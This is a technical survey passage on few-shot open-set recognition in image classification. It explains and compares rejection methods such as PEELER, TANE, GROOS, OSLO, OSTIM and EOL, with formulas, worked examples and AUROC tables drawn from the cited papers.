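Most experiments on few-shot rejection split one image collection by class. The most common choice is mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 small photographs each. Researchers train the encoder on 64 classes, tune their settings on 16 and test on the remaining 20. Tiered-ImageNet is a larger version with 608 classes, 351 of them for training. CIFAR-FS splits the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in the same proportions as mini-ImageNet.

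Each test task uses five test classes as known, with one or five labelled images per class, and usually another five as unknown. With 15 queries per class, that gives 75 known and 75 unknown queries. Researchers average the AUROC over hundreds of tasks. All ten classes are new to the encoder, but they come from the same dataset as its training classes.

This design also lets researchers simulate the test during training. They can pick ten training classes at random, give the model labelled examples of five and treat the other five as unknown. Most trained rejectors learn roughly this way.

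### Learning from simulated unknowns

The 2019 paper by Kuan-Chieh Wang and others, the source of the MinDist score, also proposed a rejector with a learned class boundary, called LCBO for short. Kvinge and colleagues describe it as a small neural network h that takes a prototype cₖ and a query's features x and returns a number for how well the two match. The confidence score is the best match among the known classes:

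confidence(x) = maxₖ h(cₖ, x)

The classifier rejects a query when its confidence in the prediction falls below a threshold. The network can learn to give less weight to features that vary a lot within classes, which plain distance cannot do. But it learns this from the training classes, so its boundary may not suit the classes of a new task.

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, trained the encoder itself on simulated unknowns. Their method, PEELER, minimizes

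−Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σ Σₖ p(k | x) log p(k | x)

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss over known queries. The second is the negative entropy of the class probabilities, summed over simulated unknowns, so it is lowest when all five probabilities are 1/5. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. If training succeeds, unknown queries get a low maximum probability, and a threshold on that probability can reject them.

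With a softmax over distances, equal probabilities mean equal distances to all the prototypes. The loss is therefore lower at positions like (2,10) in the earlier two-dimensional example than at positions like (−10,0). It doesn't push unknowns far from the prototypes, because a point midway between them gives an equally low loss.

PEELER also replaces ordinary distance with a Mahalanobis distance that gives each class its own variance for every feature. Five images are too few to estimate these variances reliably, so a second network predicts the inverse variances from each support image, and the method averages its predictions over the class. On mini-ImageNet at five shots, the AUROC was 66.0% for plain prototypes, 67.9% with the entropy loss, 66.5% with the learned variances and 69.9% with both. In one-shot tasks, PEELER's AUROC unexpectedly rose from 61.7% with five known classes to 75.0%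 with ten, even though each extra prototype is another one that an unknown query could fall close to. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that a more varied set of known classes makes rejection more robust.

Also in 2020, Jeong and Kim, in *OOD-MAML*, had the system invent some of its own unknowns. They started from MAML, a training scheme that searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps on the support set yield a good classifier. OOD-MAML treats each known class as a separate yes-or-no problem. The labelled images of a class are all "yes" examples, so a gradient step on them alone would produce a classifier that answers yes to everything. To prevent this, the method keeps three or five fake images, whose pixels training adjusts along with the starting weights. Adapting to a class then takes three steps:

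1. Update the weights, with the labelled images as "yes" examples and the fakes as "no" examples.
2. Change the pixels of the fakes in the direction that makes the updated classifier most wrong about them. This tends to move them closer to the class.
3. Update the weights again, with both the original and the altered fakes as "no" examples.

A five-way task needs five such classifiers. The system rejects a query if all five outputs fall below a threshold, and otherwise chooses the class with the highest output. The number of classes can change from task to task without retraining.

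OOD-MAML's large published gain over ODIN was measured with the two detectors at very different levels of strictness. On mini-ImageNet, with thresholds meant to accept 95% of known queries, OOD-MAML rejected 67.7% of the unknown queries, while ODIN applied to prototype distances rejected 18.3%. The same table gives OOD-MAML an overall detection accuracy of only 62.1% on an equal mix of known and unknown queries. Accuracy on an equal mix is the average of the two success rates, so OOD-MAML accepted 2 × 62.07 − 67.70 = 56.4% of the known queries. By the same arithmetic, ODIN accepted 91.5%. Jeong and Kim had set OOD-MAML's threshold on tasks made from training classes, and it evidently did not carry over to tasks made from new classes. The paper gives no AUROC, which would allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

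HyperMix (Mehta et al., 2023) generates its classifier with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns each support example's features into a set of weights, and the average of these sets over a class becomes that class's part of the classifier. Training uses two kinds of image blending. One, ParamMix, blends pairs of support images and counts the weights generated from each blend towards both classes in proportion, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck counts 0.7 towards the cat weights and 0.3 towards the truck weights.

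The other, OOE-Mix, blends known queries with images from training classes outside the current task. The outside image's label is spread evenly over the five known classes. If a cat picture makes up 70% of a blend, the target probability for cat is 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76, and each of the other four classes gets 0.06. This trains the classifier to become gradually less confident as an image becomes less like the known classes. At test time, the score is still the largest softmax probability.

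At five shots, HyperMix reached an AUROC of 82.4% on CIFAR-FS and 75.0% on mini-ImageNet, compared with 78.4% and 72.7% for the same hypernetwork without either kind of blending. On CIFAR-FS, most of the gain came from using outside classes, since adding them without blending gave 81.7%. Blends of two known classes were much harder to reject, with an AUROC of 62.0% on CIFAR-FS.

Mehta and colleagues also tested Mahalanobis distance with covariances estimated from the support set. Its AUROC on CIFAR-FS was 63.7%, nearly 15 percentage points below that of the softmax probability. They traced the failure to a degenerate covariance matrix, which the rank argument in the theory section predicts. Their finding that elaborate detectors do not beat a simple baseline is convincing, but they did not include plain distance to the nearest prototype in the comparison.

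HyperMix also depends on clean labels. When one support example in ten was really an image of an unknown class, the AUROC on CIFAR-FS was 81.9%. With four in ten, it fell to 66.4%.

### SnaTCHer and plain distance

Simulated unknowns help only if they resemble the real ones. Jeong, Choi and Kim (2021) found in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency* that rejection depended strongly on whether the simulated unknowns came from the training classes nearest to the known ones or farthest from them. Their method, SnaTCHer, trains only on known classes.

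It needs a function T that takes the whole set of prototypes and adjusts each one in light of the others, usually to spread them apart. Several few-shot classifiers already contain such a function. SnaTCHer finds the prototype nearest to the query, removes it from the set and puts the query's features in its place. It then applies T to both the original set P and the altered set P′, and adds up how far the results differ:

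score(x) = Σₖ ‖T(P′)ₖ − T(P)ₖ‖

A query that belongs to the class is a good substitute for its prototype, so the sets should stay similar, whereas a query from an unknown class should change the whole set.

If T leaves the prototypes unchanged, the two sets differ only in the swapped element, and the score is exactly the distance from the query to its nearest prototype. This makes it possible to separate the benefit of SnaTCHer from the benefit of using distance at all. The AUROC figures below are for tiered-ImageNet at five shots:

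| Transformation T | Largest softmax probability | Distance to nearest prototype | SnaTCHer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Self-attention between prototypes | 74.3% | 77.6% | 82.0% |
| TaskNorm, a normalization method | 67.2% | 74.9% | 82.0% |
| Layer-task normalization, the paper's own | 69.7% | 76.2% | 80.8% |

Using distance instead of probability with unmodified prototypes adds 14 percentage points, and the best version of SnaTCHer adds fewer than three more. In their main comparison with other methods, Jeong and colleagues use the probability-based result of 65.0% for the unmodified prototypes, so SnaTCHer seems to lead by 17 points. They attribute the weakness of softmax probability to its loss of absolute distance, as in the two-dimensional example.

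### A prototype for the unknown

Another group of methods adds a point to the feature space to represent everything unknown. A query counts as unknown if it lies closer to this point than to any class prototype.

In TANE, a network generates the extra point separately for each task. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* to avoid a fixed threshold, because the best threshold for a comparable method varied across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 over 45,000 simulated tasks. An attention layer updates each known prototype using the others. The generator then averages the results and passes the average through a small network to produce the extra point, called a negative prototype. The classifier compares a query with all the prototypes by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and rejects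 the query if the negative prototype is the most similar. The main versions generate five negative prototypes and use whichever is most similar to the query.

Training treats the task as six-way classification, with "unknown" as the sixth class. It uses pairs of tasks, and each task's known queries serve as simulated unknowns for the other. In the one-shot setting, this pairing raised the AUROC by 0.6 percentage points on mini-ImageNet and 1.6 on tiered-ImageNet.

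A version called ATT-G, which also uses prototypes of the training classes, reached 79.9% on mini-ImageNet at five shots. Adding embeddings of the class names raised this to 82.1%, though the other methods don't have this information.

Huang and colleagues also tried using the average of the known prototypes as the negative prototype. They compared the versions by F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, averaged over the known classes and the unknown class. In one-shot tasks, the average prototype scored 45.6, while ATT-G scored 47.0 with one negative prototype and 48.2 with five. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a point in the middle of the classes, and using a network to choose the point adds a little more.

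### GROOS and the generic representation

Kvinge and colleagues' method, GROOS, also uses an extra point, but keeps it fixed while the encoder learns to arrange the data around it. They call this point the generic representation because it stands for the data as a whole rather than any one class. They add a linear layer to the encoder and place the generic representation at the origin.

For each query, the algorithm computes the distances d₁, …, dₖ to the class prototypes and the distance d₀ to the generic representation. It then gives the generic representation its own share of the softmax:

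φ(x) = exp(−d₀) / [exp(−d₀) + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)]

If φ exceeds a threshold t, the algorithm rejects the query. Otherwise, it assigns the query to the nearest class prototype. (One sentence in the paper's main text reverses this rule. The formal algorithm has it right, since a high φ means that the query is relatively close to the generic representation.)

A little algebra connects GROOS to the energy score. With E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ), the log-odds of rejection are

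log[φ / (1 − φ)] = E(x) − d₀

GROOS scores a query by its energy minus its distance to the generic representation. Kvinge and colleagues also tested a variant called background detection, which replaces that distance with a constant and therefore ranks queries exactly as energy does.

The subtraction can make a query that is far from everything look familiar. Suppose the generic representation is at (2,0) in the earlier two-dimensional example, halfway between class A at (0,0) and class B at (4,0). The known query at (1,0) gets φ = 0.47 and the unknown at (−10,0) gets 0.12, so the unknown looks more familiar. Moving further left increases the energy and the distance to the generic representation equally, so φ stays at 0.12 however far the query moves. Energy alone orders the two queries correctly. GROOS relies on training to bring unknowns towards the centre, but this isn't guaranteed to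 happen for kinds of data absent from training.

#### The distance inequality

Known classes change from task to task, so an image x of class c must be handled correctly whether or not c has labelled examples. If it does, x should be closer to its own prototype γ_c than to the generic representation γ₀. If it doesn't, x should be closer to γ₀ than to the prototype of any other class. Together with correct classification, these conditions require

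‖h(x) − γ_c‖ < ‖h(x) − γ₀‖ < ‖h(x) − γ_c′‖ for every other class c′

where h is the encoder with its added layer. This treats the decision as a choice of the nearest point, without a separate threshold. Kvinge and colleagues call a position viable for class c if it satisfies the inequality, and prove three propositions about viable positions, all for fixed prototypes.

Proposition 4.1 divides the feature space into cells. The points that define them are the prototypes and the generic representation, and the cell boundaries are equally far from the two points in each pair. Within a cell, the order of the points from nearest to farthest is the same everywhere. The viable cells for class c are those where γ_c is nearest and γ₀ is second nearest.

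A class may have no viable position (Proposition 4.2). In ordinary prototype classification, every class has some region where its queries get the right label, as long as the prototypes differ. With a generic representation γ₀, this can fail. For example, if γ₀ is at (1,0), the prototype of class 1 at (0,0) and the prototype of class 2 at (−1,0), a point viable for class 2 needs a first coordinate below 0 to be closer to the class 2 prototype than to γ₀, and above ½ to be closer to γ₀ than to the class 1 prototype. No point meets both conditions, because the class 1 prototype lies between the class 2 prototype and γ₀. If four prototypes instead surround γ₀ at equal distances, like the points of a compass, every class has a viable region.

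Proposition 4.3 states that if every class has a viable region, each of these regions borders the core, the region where γ₀ is the nearest point. In the proof, a straight line runs from a point in the viable region of class c to γ₀. Along the first part of the line, γ_c remains the nearest point and γ₀ the second nearest. Once the line crosses the boundary between these two, γ₀ is the nearest point for the rest of the line, so the line passes directly from the viable region into the core. The classes therefore surround the generic representation like the petals of a flower, a pattern that appeared in plots of a low-dimensional feature space.

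This arrangement is easier to achieve with many features. Suppose all the prototypes are equally far from γ₀. For each prototype's own position to be viable, any two must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from γ₀. At most five such prototypes fit in a plane, but in hundreds of dimensions even random directions are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

Having few labels causes a different problem, which the propositions don't cover because they keep the prototypes fixed. Take the round-cloud model from the theory section, with 512 features and a squared gap of 64 between class centres, and assume the centres lie in perpendicular directions from γ₀. The mean squared distance from a known query to γ₀ is 512 + 32 = 544. At five shots, its mean squared distance to its own prototype is 512 × 1.2 = 614, because the prototype is noisy. The inequality therefore fails for a typical known query, and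 holds on average only with more than 16 shots. A suitable threshold t can compensate for much of this offset, so there is good reason to keep it in the algorithm.

#### The centred variant

If the encoder cannot train on data like those of the task, it cannot learn to arrange their features around the origin. For this case, Kvinge and colleagues propose Centered GROOS, which moves the generic representation to the average of the features of all support examples and queries in the task and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

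The change makes the method transductive, since it needs a batch of queries before it can judge any of them. In the paper's tests, 80 of the 105 images in the average were unlabelled queries, half of them from unknown classes. A different mix of queries would move the average and could change the decision about a given image. The paper compares Centered GROOS with methods that judge each query separately, although Centered GROOS has this extra information.

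### How the methods compare

Kvinge and colleagues tested all five rules on CIFAR-100, on CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. All tasks had five known classes and five shots. The main encoder was a ResNet-18 that started from weights trained on ImageNet and then trained further on part of each dataset. They repeated the experiment with a much smaller encoder of four convolutional layers. The AUROC figures were:

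| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Omniglot | CUB-200, small encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinDist | 88.6% | 89.2% | 99.5% | 66.7% |
| LCBO | 84.7% | 87.6% | 99.3% | 72.0% |
| Background detection | 86.9% | 88.0% | 98.9% | 60.4% |
| GROOS | 90.2% | 90.6% | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| Centered GROOS | 88.4% | 89.5% | 99.5% | 65.4% |

With the larger encoder, GROOS beats MinDist by about one and a half percentage points on the two harder datasets. LCBO is the best rule on all three datasets with the small encoder, but the worst on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200 with the larger one. The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of rule. Changing the encoder shifts MinDist's score on CUB-200 by more than 20 points, while the best and worst rules with the larger encoder are only three points apart.

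The ImageNet starting weights probably account for part of this. ImageNet contains many bird species and everyday objects, so the held-out classes of CUB-200 and CIFAR-100 were not entirely new to the encoder.

Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning*, compared a wider range of methods as background to OSLO, their own method for batches of queries. For the methods that judge one query at a time, they subtracted the average feature vector of the training data from each image's features and scaled the result to length one. They found that centring and scaling helped every method. Their AUROC figures for these methods, all with a ResNet-12 encoder, include:

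| Method | mini-ImageNet, 1 shot | mini-ImageNet, 5 shots | tiered-ImageNet, 1 shot | tiered-ImageNet, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 65.0% | 70.6% | 69.8% | 77.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 70.9% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| PEELER | 60.6% | 67.4% | 65.2% | 73.3% |
| OpenMax | 71.3% | 77.4% | 72.4% | 77.9% |
| SnaTCHer | 70.1% | 76.6% | 74.0% | 81.9% |
| TANE (ATT-G) | 72.4% | 79.9% | 73.5% | 81.5% |

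OpenMax is an older method for classifiers trained on plenty of data. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to judge when a query is too far from a class. Boudiaf and colleagues adapted it to few-shot tasks.

Nearest neighbour requires no training beyond the encoder, yet it came within four points of the best method in every column. On one-shot tiered-ImageNet, it nearly tied for first. Some more complex general-purpose detectors did much worse. Isolation forest, which scores a point by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest, reached only 62.8% on five-shot mini-ImageNet. Boudiaf and colleagues suggest that advanced detectors overfit when they have so few examples.

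TANE probably does outperform nearest neighbour on mini-ImageNet at five shots, but the size of its 3.6-point lead is uncertain. Boudiaf and colleagues copied TANE's figures from its paper, in which the encoder was trained together with the rejector, while nearest neighbour used a ready-made encoder. TANE also classified known queries slightly more accurately (83.1%) than the simple classifier they paired with nearest neighbour (81.7%), so its features may be better.

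PEELER's figures are also copied. The 67.4% at five shots in the table matches a later rerun by Jeong and colleagues. The original paper, supposedly the source, reported 69.9% with a different encoder.

The same method's results can vary more between papers than different methods' results vary within a single paper. For OpenMax on mini-ImageNet at five shots, Jeong and colleagues reported 62.3%, Liu and colleagues 67.5%, and Boudiaf and colleagues 77.4%. The three papers used different encoders, prepared the features differently and adapted OpenMax in different ways. Almost any new method looks like a large advance over the lowest figure, but only TANE in the table above beats the highest.

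Even the better scores produce many errors. For nearest neighbour on mini-ImageNet at five shots, Boudiaf and colleagues report a precision of 61.5% at 90% recall. With equal numbers of known and unknown queries, this means catching 90 of 100 unknown queries while also rejecting about 56 of 100 known ones. The 2026 results of Yang and colleagues showed that the difficulty remains even for classifiers with full training sets.

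### What a split within one dataset leaves untested

In all of these experiments, the encoder trained on images from the same collection as the test task, which a biologist with a new kind of microscope would not have. AUROC was about as high on CUB-200 as on the much more varied CIFAR-100, even though every class in CUB-200 is a bird, which should make unknowns hard to reject. This is probably because the encoder had already learned from other bird species which details of plumage and shape matter.

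A comparison in the TANE paper suggests how much this familiarity helps. CIFAR-FS and FC100 both divide the classes of CIFAR-100 between training and testing, but FC100 keeps groups of related classes on the same side of the split. At five shots, ATT-G reached an AUROC of 84.6% on CIFAR-FS and 63.3% on FC100, a difference of 21 points between two splits of the same dataset. Its accuracy on known queries was also lower on FC100, at 61.2% compared with 86.5%. Reduced familiarity may not be the only cause, because keeping related classes together also makes the test classes more similar to each other.

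The unknowns are also always near ones, meaning they come from the same dataset as the known classes. Near unknowns are usually harder to detect, but a method that detects them can still fail on far ones, as the GROOS example at (−10,0) illustrates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested TANE only on unknowns from other categories of the same data, and they leave other domains to future work.

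Near unknowns also vary in difficulty. Mini-ImageNet contains both animals and household objects, so an unknown may look nothing like any of the five known classes. An average over random tasks combines these easy cases with ones where the unknown is an animal similar to a known one, so it doesn't show how a method would do on the similar animals alone.

This design also gives trained rejectors an advantage because their simulated unknowns come from the same collection as the real ones, and their training tasks have the same format as the test tasks. LCBO, PEELER, TANE, HyperMix and GROOS all benefit from this match, while nearest neighbour makes no use of it. The best trained methods had this advantage when their small lead over nearest neighbour was measured.

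## Experiments with unlabelled batches: learning from the queries themselves

Apart from Centered GROOS, every rejector in the previous section processed each query separately. Queries often arrive together, as when a biologist labels five images of each species and wants a computer to sort ten thousand more. Transductive methods use the whole batch. In most tests, the batch contains the usual 75 known and 75 unknown queries.

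### What a batch can show

The round-cloud model from the theory section gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose a method could pick out the 15 queries of a known class and average them with the class's single labelled example. The prototype would then be about as accurate as one built from 16 labelled examples. AUROC would rise from 75% to about 90% with the wider gap between classes, but only from 57% to 63% with the narrower gap.

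A batch also contains the unknown queries. If they form their own cluster, they can in principle reveal the direction that separates them from a known class, which the support set cannot. But 150 unlabelled points are few for finding a direction in 512 dimensions.

Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, measured how tightly images cluster by class. For each class and each image from outside it, they calculated the share of the class's own images that lay farther from the class centre than the outside image. With a ResNet-12 trained on mini-ImageNet, the average share was 0.9% for the training classes and 5.6% for the test classes. A detector that knew the exact centre of one test class would therefore have an average AUROC of 94.4%. A real task is harder because an unknown query can be mistaken for a known one if it lies near any of five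 centres. Even so, nearest neighbour reaches only about 71% with one label per class, so better-placed prototypes could plausibly help a good deal.

### Why ordinary transductive methods fail at rejection

Most transductive classifiers assume that every query belongs to a known class. One of them, TIM (transductive information maximization), starts from ordinary prototypes and moves them by gradient descent to reduce

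cross-entropy on the support set − H(average prediction) + α · average of H(prediction for each query)

H is the entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads evenly over the classes, and α is a weight. The middle term stops the method from putting all the queries in one class, and the last term rewards a confident prediction for every query.

Any confident prediction for an unknown query is wrong, but the loss still rewards confidence. Its gradient is largest for queries the classifier is moderately unsure about. With two classes whose logits differ by a, the slope of the entropy is −a·p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier class. The slope's magnitude is 0.22 at p = 0.8, nearly five times the 0.045 at p = 0.99. Boudiaf and colleagues observed that unknown queries typically start where the gradient is largest, and that TIM's predictions for them became much more confident.

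Accuracy on the known queries still improves. In the 2023 comparison by Boudiaf and colleagues, LaplacianShot, which favours giving neighbouring queries the same label, had a one-shot accuracy of 70.6% on mini-ImageNet, against 65.9% for plain prototypes. But its AUROC was 53.1%, close to chance, while plain prototypes reached 65.0% with the same softmax score. At five shots, AUROC was 57.2% for LaplacianShot and 70.6% for plain prototypes. The other four transductive classifiers in the comparison, including TIM, were also worse than plain prototypes at rejecting unknowns.

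### OSLO

Boudiaf and colleagues designed OSLO (open-set likelihood optimization) to use the batch without fitting the unknown queries in it. They start from the round-cloud model:

p(x, k) ∝ exp(−‖x − μₖ‖² / 2)

where x is an example's features and μₖ is the centre of class k. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the centres, and a share zᵢₖ of each query i for each class k, to maximize Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log p(xᵢ, k). Every query counts equally, so a far-off unknown pulls hard on the nearest centre. OSLO gives each example a weight ξᵢ between 0 and 1, the inlier score, and maximizes

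Σᵢ ξᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log p(xᵢ, k) + Σᵢ [λ_z H(zᵢ) + λ_ξ H(ξᵢ)]

The second sum covers only the queries. Its entropy terms discourage all-or-nothing values, and the constants λ_z and λ_ξ control the strength of this effect. The labelled examples keep their known classes and a weight of 1.

Nobody tells the method which queries are unknown, so it has to work out the weights along with everything else. It repeats three updates, each of which is the exact optimum when the other two quantities stay fixed:

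1. ξᵢ = σ(Σₖ zᵢₖ log p(xᵢ, k) / λ_ξ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A query that fits the current classes well gets a high weight.
2. zᵢₖ ∝ exp(ξᵢ log p(xᵢ, k) / λ_z). A low weight flattens the shares, so a suspected unknown belongs about equally to every class.
3. μₖ = Σᵢ ξᵢ zᵢₖ xᵢ / Σᵢ ξᵢ zᵢₖ. Each centre becomes a weighted average of the labelled examples and the queries.

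The final rejection score is 1 − ξᵢ. The encoder stays frozen, so OSLO can run on top of any trained model. Before starting, OSLO subtracts the average feature vector of the whole task and scales every vector to length one.

#### One round by hand

The earlier plane again has one labelled example of class A at (0,0) and one of class B at (4,0). The batch has a known query at (1,0), which belongs to A, and an unknown one at (0,4). To keep the arithmetic simple, we omit the centring and scaling and set both λ to 1. The model gives the density only up to a constant, which in step 1 determines the distance at which ξ equals one half. We use log p = 2 − (distance)²/2, so that distance is 2. The starting shares come from an ordinary softmax.

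| | Known query (1,0) | Unknown query (0,4) |
|---|---|---|
| log p for A and for B | 1.5 and −2.5 | −6 and −14 |
| Starting share in A | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| Inlier score ξ | 0.81 | 0.002 |
| New share in A | 0.96 | 0.505 |

As in the first worked example, the softmax gives the unknown query higher confidence than the known one, but the inlier score is far lower for the unknown query. In step 3, the known query therefore enters A's average with a weight of 0.81 × 0.96 = 0.78, and the unknown one with a weight of about 0.001. A's centre moves from (0,0) to (0.44, 0.00). The known query is now 0.56 from the centre, and the unknown one is still 4.0 away.

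If every weight were fixed at 1, as in ordinary maximum likelihood, A's centre would move to (0.33, 1.34). The known query's distance from the centre would rise from 1 to 1.5 and the unknown query's would fall from 4 to 2.7, so using the batch would make the two harder to tell apart.

OSLO can make the same mistake with near unknowns. With 15 known queries at (1,0) and 15 unknown ones at (0,1.5), the unknown queries get an inlier score of 0.71, not far below the 0.81 of the known ones, and A's centre moves to (0.50, 0.68). The known queries' distance from the centre falls from 1 to 0.84, and the unknown queries' distance falls from 1.5 to 0.96.

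#### Results and ablation

On mini-ImageNet, OSLO reached an AUROC of 74.9% at one shot and 82.6% at five. TANE did best among methods that judge one query at a time, with 72.4% and 79.9%. At five shots, OSLO rejected about 44% of known queries when catching 90% of unknown ones, compared with 56% for nearest neighbour. OSLO was also slightly more accurate on known queries than any of the closed-set transductive methods.

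An ablation at one shot separates the effect of the inlier score from the effect of refining the centres:

| Version | Accuracy on known queries | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier score from the first update only | 66.6% | 71.8% |
| Full optimization, ignoring the score | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| Full optimization, using the score | 71.7% | 74.9% |

Ignoring the score cuts AUROC by ten points, to below its starting value, as in the hand calculation. This drop also shows that the use of softmax confidence is not the only reason ordinary transductive methods do poorly. Refining the centres properly has a much smaller effect, adding about three points over the first update. The first update is hardly better than nearest neighbour (70.9%).

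### OSTIM and its outlier logit

The 2022 paper by Boudiaf and colleagues had taken a different route, giving TIM a place to put the unknown queries. Their method, OSTIM, adds one more output to the K known classes. The similarity lₖ between a query and class k is the cosine of the angle between them, measured from the average feature vector of the task. The logit for the extra output is

l_out = −(l₁ + … + l_K) / K

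A query with a similarity of 0.8 to one of five classes and −0.1 to the other four gets an outlier logit of −0.08, while a query with a similarity of −0.2 to all five gets +0.2. The outlier logit has an implicit prototype directly opposite the average of the known prototypes.

A softmax over all K + 1 logits gives the probability that the query is unknown. With E(x) for the energy score of the K similarities, its log-odds are

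log[p_out / (1 − p_out)] = E(x) − (l₁ + … + l_K) / K

so OSTIM combines energy with the average similarity to the known classes. It then minimizes TIM's loss over all K + 1 outputs for 200 gradient steps. The loss still rewards confidence about every query, but an unknown query can now satisfy it by moving confidently to the extra output.

OSTIM's AUROC on mini-ImageNet was 74.3% at one shot and 83.8% at five, about the same as OSLO's. The ablation, on one-shot tiered-ImageNet, uses the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance is also 50% here. The full method scored 78.7% and nearest neighbour 74.0%. Replacing the implicit prototype with a separately learned one lowered the score to 71.1%, probably because the extra prototype has to be learned from very little data. Skipping the 200 steps lowered it only to 77.5%, and centring on the encoder's training data instead of the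 task lowered it to 77.1%. The steps and the task centring are the two uses of the batch, so each adds less than two points on its own, though no experiment removed both at once.

### The imbalance that EOL corrects

Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *EOL* that OSTIM treats "unknown" as a class of the same size as the others. The standard batch has 15 queries for each of the five known classes and 75 unknown queries, which all belong in the single extra output. The loss term that spreads predictions over the outputs is optimal when each of the six outputs receives a sixth of the batch, or 25 queries, so it pushes about 50 unknown queries towards the known classes.

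EOL (enhanced outlier logit) changes OSTIM in three ways:

- It computes the probability that a query is known separately, from the energy of its similarities, and applies the softmax only among the known classes. (The printed formula has the energy with the wrong sign, which would make the least similar queries the likeliest to be known.)
- A setting b between 0 and 1 represents the expected share of unknown queries. It shifts the probability of being known, and the loss weights each output by the inverse of its expected share. The reward for confident predictions now covers only the known classes.
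- Each class's similarity gets its own scale and offset, which the method learns from the batch along with the prototypes. This is meant to correct overconfidence, since the method uses its own predictions as provisional labels.

The AUROC figures below are for five-shot mini-ImageNet. The second column averages over batches of 150 queries in which a low share, half or a high share are unknown.

| Method | Half the queries unknown | Average over three mixes |
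|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| OSLO | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| OSTIM | 83.8% | 82.0% |
| EOL | 87.2% | 84.5% |

EOL leads in both columns, but its advantage over OSTIM is smaller on the varied mixes than on the balanced one, which is surprising for a method built to handle imbalance. The mix doesn't affect nearest neighbour, which scores each query without using the rest of the batch.

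### Dependence on the mix and size of the batch

The average covers three mixes, and EOL's results differ widely between them. In an ablation by Ochal and colleagues, its AUROC was 89.8% when 80% of the queries were unknown, 87.4% when half were, and 77.9% when only 20% were. The last figure is less than two points above nearest neighbour, and without the learned scales and offsets it was 74.7%, below nearest neighbour. With 30 unknown queries among 150, catching 27 of them meant rejecting about 73 of the 120 known ones.

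A user who expects mostly known queries, which is probably the usual case, would therefore gain little from the batch. The best value of b also rose with the share of unknown queries, from about 0.3 at 20% to 0.5 at 50% and 0.7 at 80%. The user has to guess this share in advance, and Ochal and colleagues leave estimating it from the batch to future work.

OSTIM's formula suggests one reason why having few unknowns is a problem. If nearly all the queries are known, the task average lies in the middle of the known classes. Relative to that average, the known prototypes point in all directions and largely cancel out, so the outlier logit stays near zero for every query and the score is close to plain energy.

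Performance also depends on whether the unknown queries resemble each other. The usual batch takes them from five classes, which Boudiaf and colleagues call a very strong assumption. When they drew the same number of unknown queries from all the remaining test classes of mini-ImageNet, OSLO became more accurate on known queries but worse at rejecting unknown ones, though it was still the best method in that comparison. A real collection may contain debris, faulty images and dozens of rare species, which would resemble each other even less.

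Small batches give smaller gains. Boudiaf and colleagues varied the number of queries per known class from 1 to 30, with as many unknown queries as known ones. Of the transductive methods, only OSLO got better at rejecting unknown queries as the batch grew. With one query per class, it did about as well as a simple classifier combined with nearest neighbour. Poorer features also reduce the benefit, at least for accuracy. OSLO's accuracy lead over that simple combination fell from more than six points on tiered-ImageNet to about two on aircraft.

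### CoLOR: a new class among shifted known ones

In all of these tests, the queries from known classes look like the labelled examples. When they don't, a batch is harder to interpret, because a group of unfamiliar queries could be a new class or a known class that has shifted. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) studies this case, using a labelled dataset of known classes and an unlabelled one in which those classes have shifted and a new class has appeared. This is a form of support-to-query shift, although the labelled sets are far larger than a few-shot support set.

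They first prove that the problem can be impossible to solve. Suppose inputs come in four kinds. The labelled data are almost entirely kinds 1 and 2, with very rare examples of 3 and 4, while the unlabelled data are half kind 3 and half kind 4. Kind 3 could be a rare form of a known class that has become common while kind 4 is new, or the reverse. Both possibilities produce exactly the same data, so an algorithm that gets one right gets the other wrong.

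Two assumptions rule out this case. The first is that some rule in the model family perfectly separates the new class from the known ones. The second is that every form a known class takes in the unlabelled data can also occur, however rarely, in the labelled data. Any input that can't occur in the labelled data must then belong to the new class, and a learner with unlimited data can identify it.

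An obvious approach is to train a domain discriminator, a classifier that tells unlabelled inputs from labelled ones, and to treat the inputs that look most typical of the unlabelled set as new. With limited data, the discriminator can learn the shift among known classes instead of learning to recognise new ones. Suppose bakeries make up 10% of the labelled photographs and 60% of the unlabelled ones, while mountains make up 7% of the unlabelled ones and none of the labelled. The discriminator can reduce its error much more by learning to recognise bakeries than mountains.

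CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, instead looks for a rule that flags at least a given share of the unlabelled data with as few false alarms as possible on the labelled data. For a share of 7%, flagging mountains causes no false alarms, whereas flagging all bakeries would give a false-alarm rate of 10%. Because the true share is unknown, CoLOR trains ten detectors at once for shares between 2% and 45%, on the same features, together with a classifier for the known classes. It then keeps the detector that flags the most held-out unlabelled data while flagging less than 1% of the held-out labelled data.

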